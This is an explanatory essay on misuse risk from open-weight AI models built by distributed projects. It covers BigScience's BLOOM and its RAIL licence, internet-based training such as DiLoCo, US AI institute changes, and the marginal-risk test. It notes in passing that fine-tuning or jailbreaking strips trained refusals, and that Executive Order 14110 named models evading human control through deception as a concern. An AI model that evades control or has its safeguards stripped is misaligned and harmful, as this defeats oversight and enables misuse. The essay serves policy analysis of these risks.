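# Managing misuse risk in open AI projects spread across many countries

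## Open models, misuse and the bodies that write guidance

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and change the model. Some published models come from distributed projects, in which volunteers, universities and firms in several countries build a model together with nobody in overall charge.

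Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Governments, standards bodies and state-backed testing institutes have written much advice on reducing it. Most of that advice assumes a single developer who trains the model, decides whether to release it and is responsible for it afterwards. A distributed project has no such developer, and there is much less agreement on what it should do instead. It is also unclear whether authorities in different countries would give it the same advice.

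### Weights, and what people do with them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the parameters that determine how much each aspect of the input counts. During training, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a large model this way takes an enormous amount of computing, but changing a finished model takes far less.

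Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a general model on medical letters, and someone else might fine-tune the same model on examples of it obeying harmful requests. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, so one person's model can gain skills that another person paid to train. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model slightly less accurate but small enough to run on cheaper machines. Anyone with the weights can do all three without asking permission.

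A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and change its weights. It is open-source if its makers also publish the code and enough information about the training data, all under a free licence. Companies often blur the two, and Özcan and colleagues complain that "open" releases regularly leave out the data or the full code. Researchers cannot rebuild a model from scratch without those parts, but their absence hinders misuse much less because the weights alone are enough for fine-tuning.

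### Deliberate misuse

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, separates malicious use from malfunctions. Only malicious use counts as misuse here, though the distinction is not always clear. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Those users did not misuse the model, but the next person to download it would find it easier to misuse.

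Much of the concern falls under four heads:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The fear is that a model could coach an untrained person through steps that used to need an expert. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is weaker than a finding that the models do help.
- **Cyberattack.** A model can look for flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in real operations.
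- **Sexual abuse imagery.** This covers sexual images of children, and of real adults who never consented.
- **Fraud.** Scammers use models to write messages and imitate people, and blackmailers use them to fabricate material.

The evidence on misuse risk is weakest for weapons, where the possible harm is greatest, and consists largely of tests and judgement. Many cases of fraud and intimate imagery have been documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Misuse of open models is also harder to track, because a company can look for attackers in the traffic on its own service, but nobody holds equivalent records for a model that people run at home.

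### What ends when the weights go out

A company that hosts a model can make misuse harder with several measures, called safeguards. Most of them depend on users reaching the model through the company's servers.

| Control | While the company hosts the model | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The company can check who its customers are, cap their use and ban them | Ends: a downloaded model needs no account to run |
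| Filters | Separate software blocks harmful prompts and answers | Optional: the user can leave the filter out |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many sessions | Ends: nobody but the user sees the session |
| Withdrawal and repair | The company can switch the model off, or replace it for everyone at once | Ends for every copy that people already have |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests because of how its developer trained it | Survives the download, until someone fine-tunes it away |
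| Terms of use | The company can close the account of anyone who breaks them | Survives as a licence, which is hard to enforce |

The controls in the last two rows are weaker than they look. Özcan and colleagues say that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with minimal cost and effort, and users can also get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaking). Özcan and colleagues also cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. A firm that rents out an open-weight model from its own servers can still apply the first four controls to its customers, but a customer who dislikes them can download the same model instead.

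Publishing a model openly lets researchers inspect and alter it, which they must do to study it properly. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own machines and keep its data in-house, and people who could never afford to train a large model can adapt one. Özcan and colleagues report GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on its software-sharing site in 2024, almost double the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, treats responsible openness as part of AI safety for the Global South, where access is itself a concern. The evidence for economic benefits is weaker. One study expects open-source software to add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but Özcan and colleagues concede that few studies directly measure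 the effect of open-weight models.

Critics of openness argue that nobody can recall a published model and that open models follow close behind closed ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model, behind filters and monitoring, will appear in an open model without those safeguards a year or two later. Özcan and colleagues accept that by July 2025 there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as proof of safety. Defenders of openness can fairly answer that it is some evidence, though it is poor evidence about models stronger than those already in circulation. Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what web search, closed models and other existing tools already make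 possible.

### A model with no company behind it

A hypothetical example illustrates the problem of control. Suppose that 200 contributors in 25 countries train a language model with 30 billion weights (the 30B model) on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No company runs the project. The group publishes the model on a single hosting platform, a site that stores models for others to download (Hugging Face is the best known). A stranger then fine-tunes the model.

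Its size is easy to work out. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

At the usual two bytes per weight, the finished file takes up 60 gigabytes.

The contributors who choose the training text have the first chance to reduce misuse. They can leave out, for example, papers on making viruses spread more easily. Whoever supplies the processors can refuse to start the training run or stop it partway. After training, the few maintainers who hold the upload password can test the model, train it to refuse some requests, and delay or cancel the release. This is the last point at which one decision binds everyone, and that decision may rest with three or four volunteers who have no legal authority over the other contributors.

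After the upload, the hosting platform can also act, by making people accept conditions before they download the model or by taking the page down. Neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. If someone downloads the model on the first day and quantises it to half a byte per weight, the file shrinks to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. They can then use it without the project or the platform knowing that the copy exists.

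If someone fine-tunes a copy of an open model until it no longer refuses anything and uploads the result under a new name, a platform has another chance to remove it, provided that somebody notices it and can tell where it came from. If they pass it to friends on a memory stick instead, no platform can remove it. When one of those friends uses it to defraud pensioners, the only people still able to act are the bank, the police and the pensioners themselves. The law still applies, because fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, but it applies to someone far removed from the people who built the model.

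Guidance that begins "the developer should" is hard to apply here because several people could count as the developer. The term could cover all 200 contributors, though most of them worked on only one small part. It could also refer to the maintainers, the owner of the processors, or the stranger who misused the model. Only the stranger did anything wrong, and the stranger is also the hardest to find.

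### Three kinds of body

Regulators make or enforce binding rules and can punish those who break them. The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example that covers open models. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services also apply to both open and closed models, though Özcan and colleagues find that they deal more with content control, intellectual property and user rights than with the dangers of advanced systems. A regulator needs somebody within its jurisdiction to hold responsible, and the 30B model's contributors could be spread across 25 jurisdictions, with only a handful in each.

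Standards bodies publish technical or management requirements that experts and interested parties have agreed on. ISO and IEC publish them worldwide, CEN and CENELEC for Europe, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe enough to publish, which is the first question a distributed project faces.

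AI safety institutes are newer. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* defines one as a state-backed organisation that aims to evaluate advanced models and ensure their safety. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023, and other governments followed, several of which now work together in what this account calls the Network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Institutes test models and develop the science of testing, but they usually cannot fine anyone or forbid a release. One example of their work is DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which Scale AI published in October 2026 through a partnership with the American institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its purpose as helping government agencies judge those risks.

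### The US centre and its three names

The American institute is part of NIST, so it belongs partly with the standards bodies. It has changed its name twice, which makes its documents confusing to follow. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The heading of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

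CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was renamed between late July and mid-October 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) still used the old name on 21 July, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one by 12 October. On 29 September President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NIST last modified its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the next day. The order is very probably the reason for the center's new name, though this is an inference from the dates and the vocabulary. The order did not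 change the legal definition, so "SI" in an American document means what "AI" meant before and does not imply a machine cleverer than people.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, and makes voluntary agreements with private developers. It also leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Fraud and sexual abuse imagery are not among the examples. The centre also assesses the systems of "adversary" countries, including any hidden backdoors. Abroad, it represents American interests against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation by foreign governments,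 which gives it a reason to resist some kinds of international agreement and seek others.

The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lasted a few days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head has stood in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could affect the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

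The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. For the 30B model, this matters more than the budget. The project has no company to sign a voluntary agreement, but the centre can test an open-weight model without an agreement by downloading the weights. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released openly in June 2026. A company with an agreement may receive its results privately, but the project's two hundred volunteers in 25 countries would see theirs only if the centre published them.

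## How contributors in many countries build a model together, 2021 to 2026

The 30B model is invented, but it closely resembles a real project. In 2021 and 2022, volunteers in dozens of countries, working under the name BigScience, built the language model BLOOM and published it for anyone to download. Later groups also spread the computing across machines connected over the internet. For most open-weight models, though, one company trains the model and strangers around the world then modify it. These arrangements differ considerably in who can prevent misuse and when.

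### The BigScience project

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face and the French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training). Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recall in *BigScience*, an account by participants, that the talks soon turned to training a very large language model in the open. Companies were then training such models privately, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might hurt. France granted the computing time, and the project opened in May 2021.

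The size of BigScience depends on who counts as a member. More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace only 365 who contributed directly to anything the project released. They could locate 308 contributors, who were spread across 38 countries. In its ethical charter, BigScience reported over 900 researchers from 50 countries.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, describe what they made. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and learned from 366 billion tokens of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training kept 384 GPUs busy for about three and a half months. The rule of thumb from the 30B example gives

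6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations,

which is very close to the 30B model's total. All of this happened on Jean Zay. BLOOM's builders lived on almost every continent, but its training run took place in one French computing centre, whose operators could have stopped it on any day.

Members divided the work among 30 working groups on topics such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. They wrote to each other on Hugging Face's internal chat system and in shared documents so that people in distant time zones could take part, and the groups' chairs held regular calls. They made decisions by consensus. A proposal went ahead once the group had dealt with the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise.

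BigScience's reliance on consensus was hard to reconcile with its fixed slot on a supercomputer. When the project needed a decision by a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to get it done, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without them. Two of the company's employees worked as programme managers. In a survey at the end of the project, participants commonly asked for a little more direction, though only 24 people replied. Although nobody officially ran the project, in practice it relied on Hugging Face, so a regulator looking for a responsible party would probably have started there. The company could fairly have answered that it had helped the project without controlling it.

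BigScience never became a legal entity, because creating one would have taken too long and because many people with jobs in industry could join an informal collaboration without asking their managers. Without legal status, however, the project could not pay contributors or buy licences to data, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. The organisers worried about the law from the beginning. In an article in a series by participants, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explain that they studied new regulations around the world partly so that members everywhere could do research without risking sanctions.

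BigScience tried to set common rules through a charter, which participants drafted in meetings and written comments, specialists in ethics and law revised, and members adopted through a questionnaire. It commits members to inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility, and gives anyone who disagrees with one of its values a right to object. It holds contributors accountable "both as individual BigScience contributors and as a collective research entity", but it sets no penalty and names nobody to impose one. *Stronger Together*, a 2023 paper on the charter and licence that puts the number of volunteers at over 1,000, treats this collective responsibility as something all the contributors can hold. That may work as ethics, but it is weak as a legal arrangement because a duty shared by a thousand people is very hard to enforce against any one of them. On misuse, the charter acknowledges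 that nobody can easily predict how others will use the project's work, and refers readers to the licence.

### A licence with thirteen bans

Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that BigScience wanted a licence that let outsiders examine BLOOM freely but did not allow every use of it. Members first discussed a non-commercial licence, but dropped the idea because they could not clearly define commercial use, and because whether a use makes money often matters less to the risk than other things about it. They instead wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which permits commercial use but forbids particular applications. Some of the bans drew on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal.

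The *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), available in full in ScanCode LicenseDB, has 13 bans. Users may not break any applicable law, exploit or harm minors, impersonate others, or spread verifiably false information in order to harm people. They may not publish machine-written text without disclosing its origin, give medical advice, or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. None of the bans mentions weapons or cyberattacks by name, so those come under the general ban on illegal uses.

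Anyone who passes on BLOOM, changed or unchanged, must impose the same bans on the next user. The definition of a changed version includes even a separate model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM.

BLOOM is an open-weight model but not an open-source one, because its license bans some uses and, under the free-software tradition, people may run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarizes a debate on this point, in which some argue for a different label, such as "responsible source".

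### Who could take a misuser to court

Suppose a gang in one country fine-tunes BLOOM to impersonate bank staff and rob customers in another. The gang has plainly broken the licence, but someone has to bring a case to enforce it.

The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience". The participants have no company or foundation to act for them, so an individual contributor would have to enforce the licence. That person would have to learn of the fraud, pay a lawyer and show that they own some right in the model. They would also have to choose a court, since the licence names neither a court nor a governing law.

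Ownership may be the hardest part. A licence of this kind relies on copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores them is copying without permission. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably have no copyright under American law, because they are functional, like a procedure, and are produced by an automated process rather than the human author that copyright requires. The owner could try contract law instead, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, and a gang that got its copy from a friend on a memory stick may never have agreed to anything.

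Courts outside the United States could decide differently, and the question is open even within it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* noted in August 2026 that there was still no settled precedent. One reason is a lack of lawsuits. By December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court over responsible-use terms. There were excellent test cases, because people were using open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without consent, which the licences forbade. Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually sued websites that had misused open image models, but did so under California's business law, without needing a model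 licence.

Lawmakers sometimes assume that licences work better than this. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires a provider that licenses out its system to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content. Unlike a company, BigScience had nobody who could send a revocation notice, and BLOOM's licence describes its copyright grant as irrevocable.

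### The case for and against use restrictions

Supporters of these licences can accept most of this. Jernite and colleagues hoped to dissuade people from harmful applications, and a licence can do that without a lawsuit. A hospital or bank with a compliance department will read the terms and obey them. Some officials also like the approach. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) cite a French government centre that prefers highly open models whose licences rule out unethical use. They also found that different licences use similar clauses, sometimes in almost identical words, which suggests some agreement about what to forbid. Some critics call the clauses too vague to bind anyone. In response, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asks which legal rule makes a vague licence term void, but in *Vague No Ops* (2023) he also sees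 gaps in the mechanics of enforcing the RAIL licences.

The bans also affect people who mean no harm. When yjernite invited comments for the project in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher replied that the disclosure rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A clinic that wants help interpreting test results is affected too. Henderson and Lemley think legislatures, not model publishers, should decide which uses of AI are wrong, and they warn that private terms can discourage honest research. They admit that this leaves model creators with even fewer tools against misuse.

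Evidence on compliance supports the critics. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. When a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses and relicensed the result on permissive terms 35.5% of the time. Much of this is probably carelessness, but BLOOM's requirement to pass on the bans works only if everyone in the chain follows it. If each handover independently had a 35.5% chance of losing the restrictions, only about 27% of chains with three handovers would keep them (0.645³).

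McDuff and colleagues, who favour licences that restrict use, concede that tools for spotting violations are "severely lacking". Of the roughly 650,000 models on Hugging Face with a stated licence in 2025, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had a conventional open-source licence. An earlier study found that the restricted share rose above 20% within 18 months of mid-2022, so the share has since fallen if the two counts are comparable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

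The licence is a very weak safeguard against misuse in the strict sense. It mostly restrains people who would have behaved tolerably anyway, and a fraudster who is ready to break criminal law will not be deterred by licence terms. It is more useful as a statement of what the makers consider unacceptable. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly concludes that such licences express commitments but need other forms of oversight alongside them.

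### Training a model over the internet

BLOOM needed a supercomputer because training is normally split among many chips, which need fast connections to each other. The chips have to combine their changes to the weights before any can take the next step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps. Special cables make this quick inside a data centre, but over ordinary internet connections the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

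Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, found a way to communicate much less often. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and it works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone on its own share of the text, typically for 500 steps.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The result is a list of changes, with one number per weight.
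4. The sites send each other their lists and average them.
5. The averaged change updates the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site downloads the new version.

In symbols, with *k* sites, starting weights θ and site *i*'s new weights θᵢ, the average change is

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (θ − θᵢ).

If two sites start with a weight at 0.50 and finish at 0.46 and 0.48, the weight falls by 0.03 on average. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.47, and momentum moves it a little further in the direction it has moved in recent rounds.

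The copies drift apart for hundreds of steps before they are reconciled, so it is not obvious that this should work. Douillard and colleagues tested it on a model with 150 million weights, comparing eight DiLoCo sites with a conventional run that used the same amount of computing and text but synchronised at every step. DiLoCo did slightly better with 500 times less communication, scoring 15.02 against 15.30 on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text on which lower is better. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges made perplexity only 2.9% worse than waiting 50. The method also worked well when sites dropped out or joined partway. However, the largest model in these tests had 400 million weights, which is tiny, and only later projects showed that the approach works at a useful size.

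The savings are easy to work out for a model with 10 billion weights. At full precision each weight takes 4 bytes, so one exchange is

10 × 10⁹ × 4 bytes = 40 GB.

If the sites exchange changes at every step, they send 4,000 GB over 100 steps. If they instead exchange once in those 100 steps and round each change to an 8-bit (one-byte) value, they send 10 GB. Exchanging less often cuts the total by a factor of 100, and rounding cuts it by another factor of 4, so they send 400 times less data.

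On a good office connection of one gigabit per second, 40 GB takes 320 seconds to send and 10 GB takes 80. If a training step takes 20 seconds, 100 steps take about 33 minutes. The conventional method, which sends 40 GB after every step, would add almost nine hours to that. Sending 10 GB once every 100 steps would add 80 seconds.

### The runs so far

Volunteers had trained models together before DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run that a community finished in 22 days on consumer hardware. A standard eight-GPU server would have taken more than three months. The organisers kept a list of approved participants and trusted their calculations.

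Prime Intellect took the idea to a larger scale. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first model with 10 billion weights produced by globally distributed training. The acknowledgements list 26 donors of computing power from "locations all around the world". A few are companies, such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, but most appear only under online handles such as "kiteman" and "washout_segment_0b", which would give an investigator little help in identifying them.

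Prime Intellect followed it with *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model with 32 billion weights. This time, the reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, ran on a worldwide network that anyone could join. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections because the computers don't have to synchronize as closely. The developer Nous Research used its Psyche network to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, and admitted only approved participants.

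*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports the largest of these runs, in which anyone could help train a model with 72 billion weights. When it appeared in March 2026, it exceeded every earlier run over globally distributed computers in both model size and computing used. In July, *Agora* (2026) described a smaller but more unusual run, in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, and a few of the organisers' machines trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days.

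The table compares some of these runs with BLOOM and Meta's Llama 3. The Llama 3 figures come from *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), and the last column uses the same rule of thumb as before.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Where training ran | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | One French supercomputer | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Donors' machines, over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
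| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1 trillion assumed, as for INTELLECT-1 | Anyone's machines, over the internet | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Mostly consumer GPUs, over the internet | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | Meta's own 16,000 GPUs | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3 took about 600 times as much computing to train as INTELLECT-1, and more than 80 times as much as the estimate for Covenant-72B. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 have very probably used more, which would make the gap wider.

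The quality of the results is harder to judge. Covenant-72B performs competitively against models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, but its makers admit that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in training text and methods. It is also unclear whether internet training saves money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, found promising early results mainly for models with a few billion weights, and no clear measurements of how costs compare as models grow. *Unextractable Protocol Models* is more optimistic, arguing that progress may be further along than many researchers realise, though the team behind it is developing its own method for such training. Growth in model size from 10 to 72 billion weights in about fifteen months gives this view some support.

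### Rules that look for one developer or one data centre

Some proposals for controlling AI rely on large training runs needing large data centres, which are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. An inspector could have quickly found the data centre where BLOOM was trained. To find the training run for Pluralis-8B, an inspector would have had to visit hundreds of machines that looked like gaming computers.

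Stopping such a run is also harder. One supplier could have ended BLOOM's training by switching off the machine, but a DiLoCo run continues when it loses a site, so a donor with doubts cannot stop it by withdrawing. Every DiLoCo site also holds a complete copy of the model throughout training, so any one of them can publish it even if the organisers decide after testing that it is too dangerous to release. An upload password like the 30B project's would no longer prevent publication.

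*Agora* instead splits the model itself, so each machine holds only some of the weights and no participant ever has them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* adds a method meant to prevent participants from assembling the pieces later, though it tested learning-based attacks on a model with only about 1 billion weights. If the protection holds for larger models, people could use a jointly built model only through the network that runs it, which would make accounts, filters and monitoring possible again. However, the model would no longer be open-weight, and the network's members would have to agree on what to filter.

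A rule based on total computation, such as the European thresholds, does not depend on where the processors are. Somebody still has to add up the operations and report them, and when anyone can join, the run's coordinator has to do it. So far there has always been a coordinator. Prime Intellect designed and released the INTELLECT models, Nous Research approved its participants, and Pluralis-8B's organisers ran some of the machines themselves. In these projects the computers were spread out, but control was not. BigScience was nearly the reverse, with many people sharing decisions about one computer. A regulator who treats both kinds of project as "decentralised AI" will look for the wrong thing in at least one of them. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* even uses Llama 3 as an example of decentralisation within an organisation, though Meta plainly controlled everything.

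A training run could in principle have no identifiable organiser, if somebody published the software anonymously and strangers kept it going. For now, this is a poor route to a dangerous model because such runs have much less computing power than AI companies. A malicious user would do much better to download a model that a company has already spent a great deal of money training.

### One company's model and its many descendants

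Nearly all contributors start from a model that someone else has published. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructed their family trees, some of which run to many generations. A family begins when a company publishes a model, such as IBM's Granite, and other people make their own versions of it. Models in the same family resemble each other significantly.

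*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models in a snapshot from July 2025. The links cover fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and adapters, which are small add-on files that alter how a model behaves. A merged model has at least two parents and so accounts for several links, which means the figure is not a count of derivatives. It also leaves out versions that people keep on their own machines and versions whose uploaders did not record a parent, which they have reason to omit if they have something to hide.

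Most of these descendants are rarely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models two or more steps removed from the original. A hosting platform that checked the popular originals and the models derived directly from them would therefore cover most downloads. It would not necessarily cover most misuse, because even ten downloads of a model without refusals may be enough to cause harm if they go to people who want to misuse it.

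Guidance written for a single developer fits this case better than it fits BigScience, at least until release. After that, the company doesn't know the people who change the model, and they usually don't know each other. They have no charter, working groups or calls between chairs, and many have never communicated with anyone else working on the same model.

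## The marginal-risk test and the US decision to monitor open weights, 2023 to 2024

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a government that wants to stop an open release has to act before the upload. On 30 October 2023, US President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which defined a class of worrying models and commissioned a study of what to do when their weights are "widely available".

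The order called these "dual-use foundation models". Such a model had to meet four conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally without human labelling.
- It had at least tens of billions of weights.
- People could use it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

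The examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that refused to do these things could still qualify, which makes sense for open weights because people who download them can retrain the model not to refuse.

Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. Until officials set other conditions, this duty applied from 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. The 30B model is large enough for the definition, but its 3.6 × 10²³ operations are about 280 times below the general threshold, and there is no company to report it. A separate duty applied to anyone with a very large computing cluster, but only if the machines were in a single data centre,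 so it would not have covered a training run over the internet.

The study went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, with a deadline of 270 days.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024. That month, 25 researchers proposed structuring the argument around six steps for estimating marginal risk (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). They adapted the steps from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

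A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose fraudsters using ordinary tools rob 1,000 people a year, closed chatbots raise the figure to 1,100, and a new open model would raise it to 1,120. The open model adds 20 victims if the baseline includes closed chatbots, or 120 if it includes only ordinary tools. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers allowed both comparisons, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts.

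Kapoor and colleagues worked through the case of people digitally altering photographs to make sexual images of someone without consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals, or groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures and people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and one Telegram bot with older technology produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
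3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across platforms, but the software for making them runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and then non-experts can use the result much more easily than Photoshop. A closed image generator can have guardrails, while users of an open one can easily get round them. Several real incidents had already caused clear harm.
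5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, since many run on a phone or laptop. Authorities and platforms can act against models that somebody has tailored for abuse, and against the images themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even perfect safeguards on future models would leave the old ones in circulation, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms.

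They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here and that plausible defences looked hard.

They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They assumed, however, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks less safe now. By June 2026, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) was reporting that models like Anthropic's Mythos had revealed "shocking" vulnerabilities. Because Mythos is a closed model, it raises the baseline against which the added risk of open models is measured, though it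 also increases alarm about them.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. Six left out at least part of the marginal-risk analysis. Their findings could still be correct, but none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk to society. These gaps also explain some of the disagreement among researchers. One who finds that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses may call it a threat, while another, working on a different step of the analysis, points out that the same information is on the internet.

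The inventors of the marginal-risk test acknowledge its limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to publish a model's weights, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. It also cannot make developers, social media companies and hosting platforms cooperate, even where it shows that they should.

A distributed project can still use the marginal-risk test, because none of its six steps requires control over the finished model. The 30B model's volunteers could write their six answers in a shared document before release. They would probably struggle with the answer on existing defences, because those are the responsibility of police forces, banks and platforms in many countries. Kapoor and colleagues also ask open developers to publish which safety practices they have carried out and which they are leaving to whoever uses the model next.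 Volunteers can do that with little effort, and it would help keep anyone who later modifies the model from assuming that somebody else had done the testing.

### What NTIA found

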